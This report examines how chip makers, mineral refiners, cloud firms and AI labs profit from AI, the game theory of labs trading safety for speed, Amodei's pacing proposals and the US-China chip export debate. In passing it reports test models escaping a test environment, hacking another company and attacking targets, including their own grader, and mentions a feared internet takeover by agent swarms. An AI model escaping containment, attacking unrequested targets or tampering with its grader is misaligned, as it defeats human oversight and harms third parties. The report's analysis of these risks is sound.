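# Economic interests of technology firms, chip makers and rare-earth suppliers in AI competition

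## The AI supply chain and how each company in it earns money

The artificial intelligence industry is a chain of companies that sell to one another. Refiners supply purified metals, and toolmakers and factories turn silicon into chips. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres and rent them to AI laboratories, which build models such as Claude and ChatGPT and charge businesses and individuals to use them. Because these companies earn money in different ways, they have different stakes in how fast AI develops and whether the United States and China keep trading. Those stakes affect how hard developers compete and how readily they accept limits on what they build.

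An AI race is a competition in which developers or countries gain from reaching more capable AI before their rivals. A safety constraint is a rule or commitment that makes a developer spend more, wait longer or disclose more to reduce the risk of harm, such as a commitment to test a finished model for an extra month before release. Compute is the computing capacity (chips, data centres and power) that developers need to train and run models. A frontier laboratory is a company that trains the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that one country or company can cut others off. Governments exploit chokepoints mainly through export controls, which are laws that forbid the sale of listed goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it.

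### From ore to chip

An AI chip starts as a disc of very pure silicon. Silicon is plentiful, but two Japanese firms, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, make about half of the discs. The industry also needs small amounts of scarcer metals, which fall into two groups that news reports often confuse. The first group is the rare earths, seventeen metallic elements, including neodymium and cerium, that are used in magnets, polishing powders and coatings. The second is gallium and germanium, which are used in specialised semiconductors and optical equipment. Gallium is mainly a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and germanium comes mainly from zinc ore and coal ash. Both groups belong to the wider class of critical minerals, meaning materials with few suppliers.

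China refines around nine-tenths of the world's rare earths and nearly all newly produced gallium. Lynas of Australia and MP Materials of the United States are the nearest alternatives for rare earths. Buyers of gallium and germanium can use recyclers and small refiners in Japan, Canada and Europe. Refiners earn money by selling these metals by the tonne, mainly to makers of cars, wind turbines and electronics. AI accounts for a small share of sales, but Beijing's export licensing gives the metals political importance well beyond their sales value.

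The narrowest chokepoint in the supply chain is the supply of machines that print circuits on silicon. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light with a very short wavelength (13.5 nanometres) to print finer circuits. Nikon and Canon sell an older type of machine. A factory can approach the finer patterns with these older machines by exposing the same layer several times, as Chinese chip makers do, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. ASML sells each of its advanced machines for more than $200 million and also earns money from servicing them. Its sales depend on how many factories other companies decide to build, often years before demand for the chips is certain.

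Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the main buyer of those machines. It makes chips to other firms' designs, charging for each finished wafer and for the packaging that joins processor to memory. In 2025 it took roughly 70 per cent of the world's contract chip-making revenue, and its share of the most advanced chips was higher. Samsung and Intel are the nearest substitutes, and SMIC is China's domestic one, but none could replace TSMC soon. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that advanced factories outside Taiwan remain at an early stage and may not materially reduce the risk of relying on Taiwan in the foreseeable future.

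An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it, and the Chinese firm CXMT is trying to catch up. Memory makers sell their chips at prices that swing with supply, which was short in 2026. SK Hynix reported that its revenue grew 198 per cent in the spring, and a Samsung executive expected the shortage to worsen in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results*.

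Nvidia designs the processors but owns no chip factory. It earns money by selling chips and complete systems. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it took in $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data-centre products brought in about 93 per cent of that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Its gross margin was 74.8 per cent, so it kept about three of every four dollars of revenue after the direct cost of the goods.

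Analysts have usually estimated Nvidia's share of the AI chips on open sale at above 80 per cent. Its share is lower when chips that cloud companies design for themselves are included. The largest cloud and internet companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the quarter, more than half the total, but two of them, Google and Amazon, were also developing alternatives. Google has begun to supply its own processors, TPUs, to some outside customers. AMD sells the closest general-purpose substitute. In China the leading substitute comes from Huawei, which earns its money in the same way but has to rely on less advanced factories. Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China in its forecasts because of US and Chinese controls, as Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* records.

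### Renting out the capacity

Hyperscalers are the companies that run cloud data centres on the largest scale. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold around three-fifths of the cloud market. They rent out computing capacity by the hour or under multi-year contracts, and resell AI laboratories' models to their business customers. Alibaba plays a similar role in China. Smaller specialists such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda are the hyperscalers' nearest substitutes. Techzine reported that in the first quarter of 2026, revenue grew by 28 per cent at Amazon's cloud division, 40 per cent at Microsoft's Azure and 63 per cent at Google Cloud.

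The companies have to build capacity before they can rent it out. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital investment in 2026. Amazon plans to spend the most, at $220 billion, followed by Google at $195–205 billion, Microsoft at $170 billion and Meta at $135–145 billion. In January, the four plans totaled about $640 billion. The October total was slightly lower than July's only because Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion when outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

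Meta differs from the others in this group because it earns most of its income from advertising and uses most of its compute itself. Investors have noticed this difference. When the companies reported results in July 2026, Microsoft gained about $450 billion in market value in a day because of its cloud growth, while Meta's shares fell nearly 8 per cent because of a weak sales forecast and heavy spending plans, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*. Shares in Samsung and SK Hynix, which had slumped earlier that week, recovered on the same spending news.

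About 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute was in the United States in 2025 and less than 5 per cent was in the European Union, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Google holds about a quarter of the global total.

### Selling the models

Laboratories get money from customers, who pay by subscription or by the amount of text a model reads and writes, and from investors, who pay for a share of the profits they expect later. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), which draws on the company's amended filing for its stock-market listing. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's second quarter sales show tepid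 growth compared with Anthropic* reports that OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter while its losses widened.

The expected profits are much larger than anything the laboratories have yet earned. Anthropic forecast revenue of $190–200 billion for 2028, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). That is nearly three times its third-quarter pace. Its customers have not committed to spending that much, and they can send their next task to another laboratory. Businesses supply about 80 per cent of its revenue, and an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called that revenue repeatable but not necessarily contractual.

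It can also send the task to a cheaper model. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone may download and run, trailed closed ones by only about four months. Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, offered its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, yet Anthropic still received almost two-thirds of the spending. Customers evidently pay a lot for the better model on some tasks. That premium lasts only while the model stays ahead, and OpenAI and Anthropic both cut prices over the summer.

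A laboratory's market also affects how much safety its customers demand. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes four markets: businesses, consumers, governments, and a company's own internal use. Businesses and governments tend to be averse to risk and may pay for reliability and security. Consumers often cannot judge the risks, some of which fall on other people. CNAS is concerned about internal use because outsiders see little of it. By this reasoning, a laboratory that depends on business contracts has some commercial motive for caution, though its customers will care more about a leaked database or a failed task than about harm to other people.

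### Why fixed commitments make delay costly

Buying compute late can be expensive, as Anthropic's accounts show. The company usually reserves compute 12 to 18 months ahead. In the third quarter of 2026, its customers wanted more than it had reserved, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a much higher price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Largely as a result, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The loss is weak evidence of distress, since it includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. But the shortfall in compute gave the company a strong reason to reserve more, and earlier.

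By 30 September, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, Nolan reports. That equals about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The largest commitments are to Broadcom, which designs custom chips (about $161 billion), Google ($121 billion), SpaceX's AI unit (up to $120.5 billion) and Amazon ($110 billion). According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*, about $69.8 billion is due within twelve months and nearly half of the total by the end of 2030, with the last payments due as late as 2045.

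Much of this money is owed whether or not anyone uses the machines, while revenue rises and falls with use. An earlier version of the filing listed $518 billion of computing commitments, and Observer put the unconditional share at about 80 per cent. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned slower growth could strain its liquidity and raise the risk of default under its financing agreements.

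If Anthropic held back a new model for three months to test it further, on average about $17 billion of the coming year's payments would fall due in that time. The delay would cost less than that, because older models would keep earning money. Anthropic would lose the extra sales the new model would have brought, plus the business of any customers who left for a rival. Both losses could be large, because models become outdated quickly. According to Yeni Şafak, more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the company's core plan as using its models to build their successors. If so, a delay to one model would also delay the next, which could cause a further loss that would not appear in quarterly accounts.

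Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about twice what its commitments require over the following year. A pause of a few months would be expensive but hardly ruinous, so claims that a well-funded laboratory cannot afford to wait deserve some suspicion.

Data centres face a similar problem during construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a hypothetical 100-megawatt American data centre worth roughly $10 billion over a twelve-year life. Each year of delay in opening cost about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent of that value, while a doubling of electricity prices cost $441 million. Such a site earns nearly $200 million a month when it starts running at full capacity, but a year's delay costs much less than a year's income because it mostly postpones that income. Profits worth V today are worth V/(1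 + r) if they all arrive a year late, where r is the yearly return that investors could have earned elsewhere. Idle capital adds to the cost, and a laboratory that owns or rents the site also falls behind in training its next model.

The three researchers call their conclusions tentative because much of the relevant data is private. They also measured the cost of late construction, not the cost of a safety constraint on a model. If a rule delays one model, the chips can still run older ones or serve other tenants. The $550 million figure therefore helps explain why companies hurry to build, but it probably overstates what a delayed release would cost the owner of a data centre of that size.

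Nvidia also has fixed commitments to its own suppliers, which reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $119 billion two quarters earlier. The latest increase came mainly from multi-year purchases of memory. Tom's Hardware notes that about $203 billion of the total falls in Nvidia's next financial year. If the cloud companies cut their orders, Nvidia would still have to pay for the memory. The cloud companies have more freedom to cut back, and in July some indicated that they might slow their spending if necessary.

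### Suppliers that own part of their customers

Several suppliers have invested in the laboratories that buy from them. Typically, a cloud company gives a laboratory money in return for shares or convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The laboratory agrees to buy computing capacity from the same company. Part of the investment then returns to the investor as revenue, and critics call such deals circular financing.

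Amazon's relationship with Anthropic is the clearest current case of a supplier investing in its customer. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and may invest another $20 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. In turn, Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036 and must pay the difference if it spends less. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that an amended filing put Amazon's stake after the November listing at 14.7 per cent and Google's at 13.7 per cent, both without votes. At the prices then on offer, Amazon's shares were worth $135–150 billion, more than the minimum value of the cloud contract. Amazon therefore has at least as much to gain from a rise in Anthropic's share price as from renting it machines.

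Such stakes affect their owners' reported profits even before the owners sell any shares. Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025. Microsoft, which held 27 per cent of OpenAI, subtracted $3.1 billion from its profit for OpenAI's losses in the same period, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*.

Amazon and Google have no votes with which to press Anthropic to grow faster, but some of their funding depends on growth. Amazon has agreed to lend or invest up to $15 billion more in instalments of $5 billion, each dependent on Anthropic reaching a set level of computing capacity. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding conditional on revenue targets. A laboratory that slowed its expansion for safety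 reasons could lose access to part of this money when its income was weakest.

The arrangement also concentrates risk. If AI proves less profitable than investors expect, a supplier that is also a shareholder and lender loses on its shares, loans and future sales at the same time. The International Monetary Fund has called this combination a "triple whammy", according to Yeni Şafak. Amazon and Google have some protection because they also sell their own competing models.

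### Who gains from speed, delay and division

The likely effects on income follow from what each company sells. They assume that nothing else changes, which in practice it would.

| Company type | Faster AI development | Slower AI development | A split between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mineral refiners | Little change | Little change | Chinese refiners lose foreign buyers; others gain from higher prices and state support |
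| ASML | More orders, after a lag | Fewer orders, after a lag | Lost Chinese sales, partly offset by duplicate factories elsewhere |
| TSMC | Fuller factories | Costly factories stand partly idle | Fewer Chinese orders and higher costs abroad |
| Memory makers | Higher prices and volumes | Sharp fall in prices | Lost Chinese sales; CXMT gains |
| Nvidia | Higher sales | Lower sales, with supply commitments still to pay | Lost Chinese sales |
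| Huawei | Higher sales, up to the limit of its factories | Lower sales | A home market with less foreign competition |
| Hyperscalers | More rent, if customers' demand keeps up | Less rent, but lower spending on new sites | Small direct loss; possible gains in allied countries |
| Frontier laboratories | Gains for the leaders, losses for those that fall behind | Losses for one that slows alone; unclear if all slow | Few sales lost in China; less competition if governments exclude Chinese models |

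Faster AI progress most clearly benefits the companies that sell equipment. Nvidia and the memory makers supply nearly all the competitors, so they profit whoever wins. The benefit to laboratories is less clear. Faster progress shortens the life of each model a laboratory sells and forces it to buy more compute, so it gains only if its own models stay near the front. A slowdown that bound every laboratory equally might therefore cost each one less than a short pause it took alone, and could even raise profits by easing pressure on prices. Suppliers would not share that benefit, because chip orders would fall in either case.

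Companies' interests also depend on the division between the United States and China. Nvidia and Huawei both want AI to spread quickly, but the barriers that keep Nvidia out of China send customers to Huawei. American laboratories sell little in China and have less to lose there than Nvidia does, while cheap Chinese models compete with them everywhere else. A frontier laboratory can therefore favour strict chip controls while its chip supplier opposes them, with neither acting against its commercial interest.

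## The case that commercial rivalry makes AI laboratories unsafe

A company may race towards a technology it would rather develop slowly if it expects its rivals to race anyway. Several heads of AI laboratories say they are in this position. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that a slightly slower pace might be good, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer it, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Hassabis thought he would support a pause if every company and country joined, but both men insisted that they could not slow down alone.

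In July, after two OpenAI test models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). That month, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Their account carries some weight because they work under that pressure, but it also excuses their employers.

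### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the theory behind this argument. It models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

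A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. For companies, enmity can represent how much a laboratory loses when a competitor takes the market. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, capability decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners on safety.

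If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, where e is the enmity between teams, so its expected gain is εse/µ. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n when there are n equal teams. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or keeps complete safety if that figure is above 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing its choice alone. More rivals and more enmity both lower safety.

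When all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up must accept a safety level below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth less than s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s is no more than Δ/e. At full enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety level can therefore be no higher than its lead. A lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of at most 0.2, which means at least an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

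With µ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The effect of information surprised the three researchers. A team that knows it is weak, or sees a rival close behind, has a particular reason to panic, which teams that know nothing never have. As an exception to the effect of numbers, extra teams can reduce the risk if µ is large and each team knows only its own capability, because they make a weak team that has gambled less likely to win.

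AI laboratories are closest to the public case because they can buy and test each other's released models, though not unreleased ones. Otherwise, the race model fits them badly. It has one race and one winner, while laboratories share a market and can win customers back the next year. It also treats every precaution as a delay, though some precautions make a product more reliable. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the race model does show how teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still choose a high risk of one.

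### Two laboratories, two speeds

The trap is easier to see in a smaller example with invented numbers. Two laboratories compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or fast. A laboratory gets the prize only if it finishes first and no disaster happens, so its expected payoff is 100 × its chance of finishing first × the chance of no disaster. A fast laboratory facing a careful one finishes first 80 per cent of the time. If the risk of disaster is 15 per cent, its expected payoff is 100 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 68.

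| Choices | Chance of finishing first | Disaster risk (lower case) | Payoffs (lower case) | Disaster risk (higher case) | Payoffs (higher case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50% each | 5% | 47.5 each | 5% | 47.5 each |
| One fast | 80% fast, 20% careful | 15% | 68 fast, 17 careful | 45% | 44 fast, 11 careful |
| Both fast | 50% each | 25% | 37.5 each | 60% | 20 each |

In the lower case, a laboratory does better by going fast whatever its rival does. It gets 68 instead of 47.5 if the rival is careful, and 37.5 instead of 17 if the rival goes fast. Both laboratories therefore go fast, and each ends up with 10 less than if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to be careful does not help, because each laboratory would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain the other would keep its word.

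The payoffs leave out the harm to everyone else. A laboratory that speeds up against a careful rival gains 20.5, costs the rival 30.5 and adds ten percentage points to the risk of disaster for the public. Part of this risk falls on others, so the laboratory ignores it. That part is called a hazard externality. The laboratory would choose care if a disaster also cost it more than 205 of its own money, because ten extra points of risk would then outweigh the gain of 20.5. But 205 is more than twice the prize, and a company can hardly lose more than everything it owns, however much damage it does.

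In the higher case, care now yields 47.5 against a careful rival and speed only 44, so two careful laboratories would both stay careful. Against a fast rival, speed still yields more, 20 compared with 11. Mutual care and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what each laboratory expects of the other. With these payoffs, a laboratory should be careful only if it is more than 72 per cent sure that its rival will be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, draw the same distinction for states, between "Preemption", where only racing is stable, and "Trust", where both sides prefer a mutual pause but fear being exploited.

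So greater danger can make cooperation easier, if the laboratories believe the danger is real. In this example, a laboratory with a careful rival does best by being careful too only when the risk with one fast laboratory exceeds about 41 per cent. Few executives are likely to think the risk from their own next model is anywhere near that high.

Verification can help even when the risk is lower. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an agreement between two states in which the side that breaks it first has little better than even odds of winning if the other side detects the breach quickly. If the same holds in the lower-risk case here, a laboratory that secretly speeds up gets 68 if its rival doesn't notice, but only 37.5 if the rival notices at once and speeds up too. Keeping the agreement would give it 47.5, so cheating is no longer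 worthwhile once the chance of prompt detection is above about two-thirds.

Detection on that scale would be difficult. Satellites could count the missiles that Cold War arms treaties limited, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out. An inspector would have to be inside the company to tell the difference.

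### Amodei's argument for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" and so worsen the risks of AI. He therefore proposes pacing, or deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

Amodei gives two reasons for acting now. AI has advanced much faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because models increasingly help to build their successors. In the July incident at OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents also attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the system that graded their work. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Much of the urgency of his case depends on this worry, which is based on his own judgement.

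A delay helps only if somebody uses the time well, and Amodei believes researchers could now do so. Current models show faults such as deception and loss of control, which researchers can study directly, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He accepts that a pause in 2023, when an open letter called for one, would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about these faults.

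Amodei's plan has three steps. Each laboratory admits outside evaluators to work inside the company and check its practices, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments then try to reach an understanding with China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei expects voluntary standards to work better when evaluators can verify compliance, but he considers regulation more effective because it also binds companies that refuse to cooperate.

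The two-laboratory example shows why Amodei attaches so much importance to coordination. If one laboratory slows down alone, its chance of winning falls from 50 to 20 per cent, but if both slow down, their chances stay even and the prize is more likely to survive. This is roughly what he means when he writes that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage".

Altman agreed that frontier AI development needs pacing and promised to let evaluators in, and Elon Musk replied "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. The argument about incentives also persuades people who distrust Amodei. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially under the company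 that is currently winning.

In a post quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei says Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This complicates the argument, because no laboratory would do that in the lower case of the two-laboratory example. It is possible in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a leader can use its lead to improve safety. If that explains the delay, laboratories can slow down alone, but only by as much as they are ahead, and they will slow down less as rivals catch up.

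### Why a chip supplier may prefer the race

Suppose that both laboratories buy chips from one supplier and pay before either has won. A careful laboratory spends 10 and a fast one spends 15, so the supplier sells 20 if both are careful and 30 if both are fast. In the lower case, a laboratory still does better by going fast, even after paying for chips. It gets 53 instead of 37.5 against a careful rival, and 22.5 instead of 7 against a fast one. If both laboratories agreed to be careful instead of fast, each would gain 15, but the supplier would sell 10 less.

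A disaster might also destroy the supplier's future business. If both laboratories race, the risk of disaster rises by twenty percentage points, so the supplier would prefer that they take care if its later sales were worth more than 50. Owning part of the laboratories would also give it a reason to prefer care, but with these numbers it would have to own a third of each just to be indifferent, whereas Amazon and Google each own less than 15 per cent of Anthropic.

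The conflict exists only if careful laboratories buy fewer chips, and they may not. Safety researchers need chips to train experimental models and test finished ones, and laboratories also use them to answer customers. If the careful laboratory spent another 5 on these tasks, the supplier would sell 30 with or without a race and have no reason to prefer one. The Observer opinion article *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues that chip makers and data centres "should carry on as they are" while laboratories test new models for longer before release.

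The policy in that article is milder than Amodei's, since it would slow releases but not development. Even under Amodei's policy, laboratories would continue to train models, and they could use any freed capacity to serve customers. Anthropic was already short of compute in the third quarter of 2026, so it would have used spare chips immediately. The greater risk to suppliers is a fall in later orders. Cloud companies and laboratories are buying ahead of demand because they expect much better models soon, and they might order less if they expected those models to arrive later.

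### The race to the top

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but describes a "race to the top" that can counteract it. In that race, a company adopts a responsible practice and shows that it can still succeed. Recruits, and sometimes customers and the media, reward the company, so its rivals copy the practice.

Amodei's main example is hiring. Many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because researchers are scarce and can choose their employer. But Amodei gives no figures, and thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices because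 they want a job there, which would give rivals a false impression of what recruits care about.

The reward for safety would also have to be large. In the lower case of the two-laboratory example, speed is worth an extra 20.5 whatever the rival does, so neither laboratory would change its choice unless recruits and customers made care worth more than a fifth of the prize. A reward of that size is easier to imagine for visible practices that take little effort, such as publishing a risk report, than for a long delay to a new model.

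Amodei also admits that while the race to the top works best for the leading company, which can pull the others upwards with more force, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He argues that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall and that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Thezvi replies that Anthropic is running both races at once and so induces its rivals to do the same, which is a bad trade-off if even the best current safety practices fall well short of what is needed. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place. The higher case of the two-laboratory example supports his objection, because a laboratory that goes fast to lead gives its rival a reason to go fast too, even if the rival would have matched its caution.

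## The cases for selling advanced chips to China and for withholding them

An American laboratory that considers slowing down has to consider Chinese rivals as well as American ones. Washington affects the strength of the Chinese rivals mainly through the chips they can buy. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed weaker chips to fit the rules. In early 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, that one of these, the H800, had slower links between chips, and that another, the H20, could run models well but was poorly suited to training them. In December 2025 the White House loosened the rules to let approved Chinese buyers purchase the H200, a stronger chip, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025).

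Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and several White House advisers want American companies to sell chips as widely as possible. Anthropic wants the government to keep advanced chips out of China. Both sides want the United States to stay ahead, but their arguments depend on different assumptions.

| Question | The case for selling needs | The case for withholding needs |
|---|---|---|
| Do chip sales create dependence? | Buyers stay with American chips and software, and preferably with American models | Buyers use the chips to train competing models, and leave when they can |
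| How fast can China replace the chips? | Fast enough that a ban mainly helps Huawei | Too slowly to matter before very capable AI arrives |
| Does a lead make AI safer? | No lead is needed, because developers can be both fast and safe | Developers use part of the lead to be careful |

### Market share as leadership

Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser on AI, has summed up the case for selling as "Winning the AI race = market share." The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 argues that if American companies sell the whole "stack" of hardware, models, software, applications and standards, other countries will build on it and have less reason to adopt a rival's. Officials see a precedent in Huawei, which sold 5G telephone networks around the world. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, believes that countries turned down Western alternatives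 because the United States had not put together a package to export. David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar at the time, feared that Huawei chips and DeepSeek models would repeat that success in poorer countries.

Krishnan's argument was about the world market, and he was more careful about China itself. AI Frontiers reports that in 2025 he acknowledged a "bipartisan and broad concern" about what could happen to the chips once they were physically inside the country.

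Nvidia's position is that every chip it cannot sell in China becomes demand for Huawei. At the All-In Summit in Los Angeles in September 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the result of the AI race depends on how well a country gets AI into businesses, schools, laboratories and factories, as well as on who builds the strongest model first, according to Kiến Thức's *Jensen Huang nói AI đã bước vào kỷ nguyên siêu trí tuệ*. He added that open models make national borders hard to draw, because anyone can download and adapt them.

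This definition of winning suits Nvidia well, because its forecasts exclude data-centre sales in China, so any sales there would be extra. That is a good reason to check Huang's claims, but Nvidia also knows better than most how customers choose chips.

### What a chip sale ties the buyer to

Chinese AI developers depend on American chips. Of 103 models they created in 2024, they trained 100 on American hardware, according to AI Frontiers. Most of that hardware came from Nvidia, whose programming software, CUDA, is more mature than Huawei's equivalent. A laboratory that has built its tools around CUDA has to spend time and money to switch.

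But the same figure counts against Krishnan's larger claim, because all 103 models were Chinese. A country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment must also use Huawei's 5G software, whereas an Nvidia chip can run any model. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most popular family of open models, and many of its users were Western companies running it on American chips. Dean Ball, the main drafter of Trump's executive order on AI exports, has conceded that the United States could subsidise data centres abroad and then find them running Chinese models. He proposes that American laboratories, chip suppliers and data-centre operators build and run services abroad together, as OpenAI has begun to do. Most of the export deals up to December 2025 were hardware sales without such terms, so America's share of the chip market did little to win market share for its models.

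Dependence also lasts only as long as Beijing allows it. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee by Anthropic's head of national security, argues that China aims to free itself from foreign suppliers while making other countries depend on Chinese ones. On this view, Chinese companies would buy Nvidia's chips only while Huawei's were worse. Beijing's own restrictions on Nvidia are consistent with that aim, since a government content to depend on American chips would have no reason to limit them.

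AI Frontiers favours a middle course in which American cloud companies rent foreign customers access to chips in the United States or closely allied countries. The provider could check who the customer is, watch for forbidden uses and cut off access, none of which is possible after a sale. Amodei told ChinaTalk that rented access worried him less than exported chips because it can be cut off, although he wanted the government to eventually stop large-scale renting. The proposal also has a commercial beneficiary, since renting would move revenue from Nvidia's foreign customers to American hyperscalers.

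### Compute as the input that governments can control

Anthropic argues for withholding advanced chips on the grounds that China already has the other main resources for building frontier AI. It has talented researchers and plenty of data, and in 2024 it added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States. Chhabra told the senators that China meaningfully lags only on compute, and that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them is the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let it catch up. Governments can restrict shipments of chips and tools more easily than the spread of ideas, especially when so few companies make these goods.

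The argument also depends on compute mattering a great deal. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. Each gain of 20 percentage points takes ten times the spending. McGuire, a former official, recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that the Biden administration designed its controls on a similar theory.

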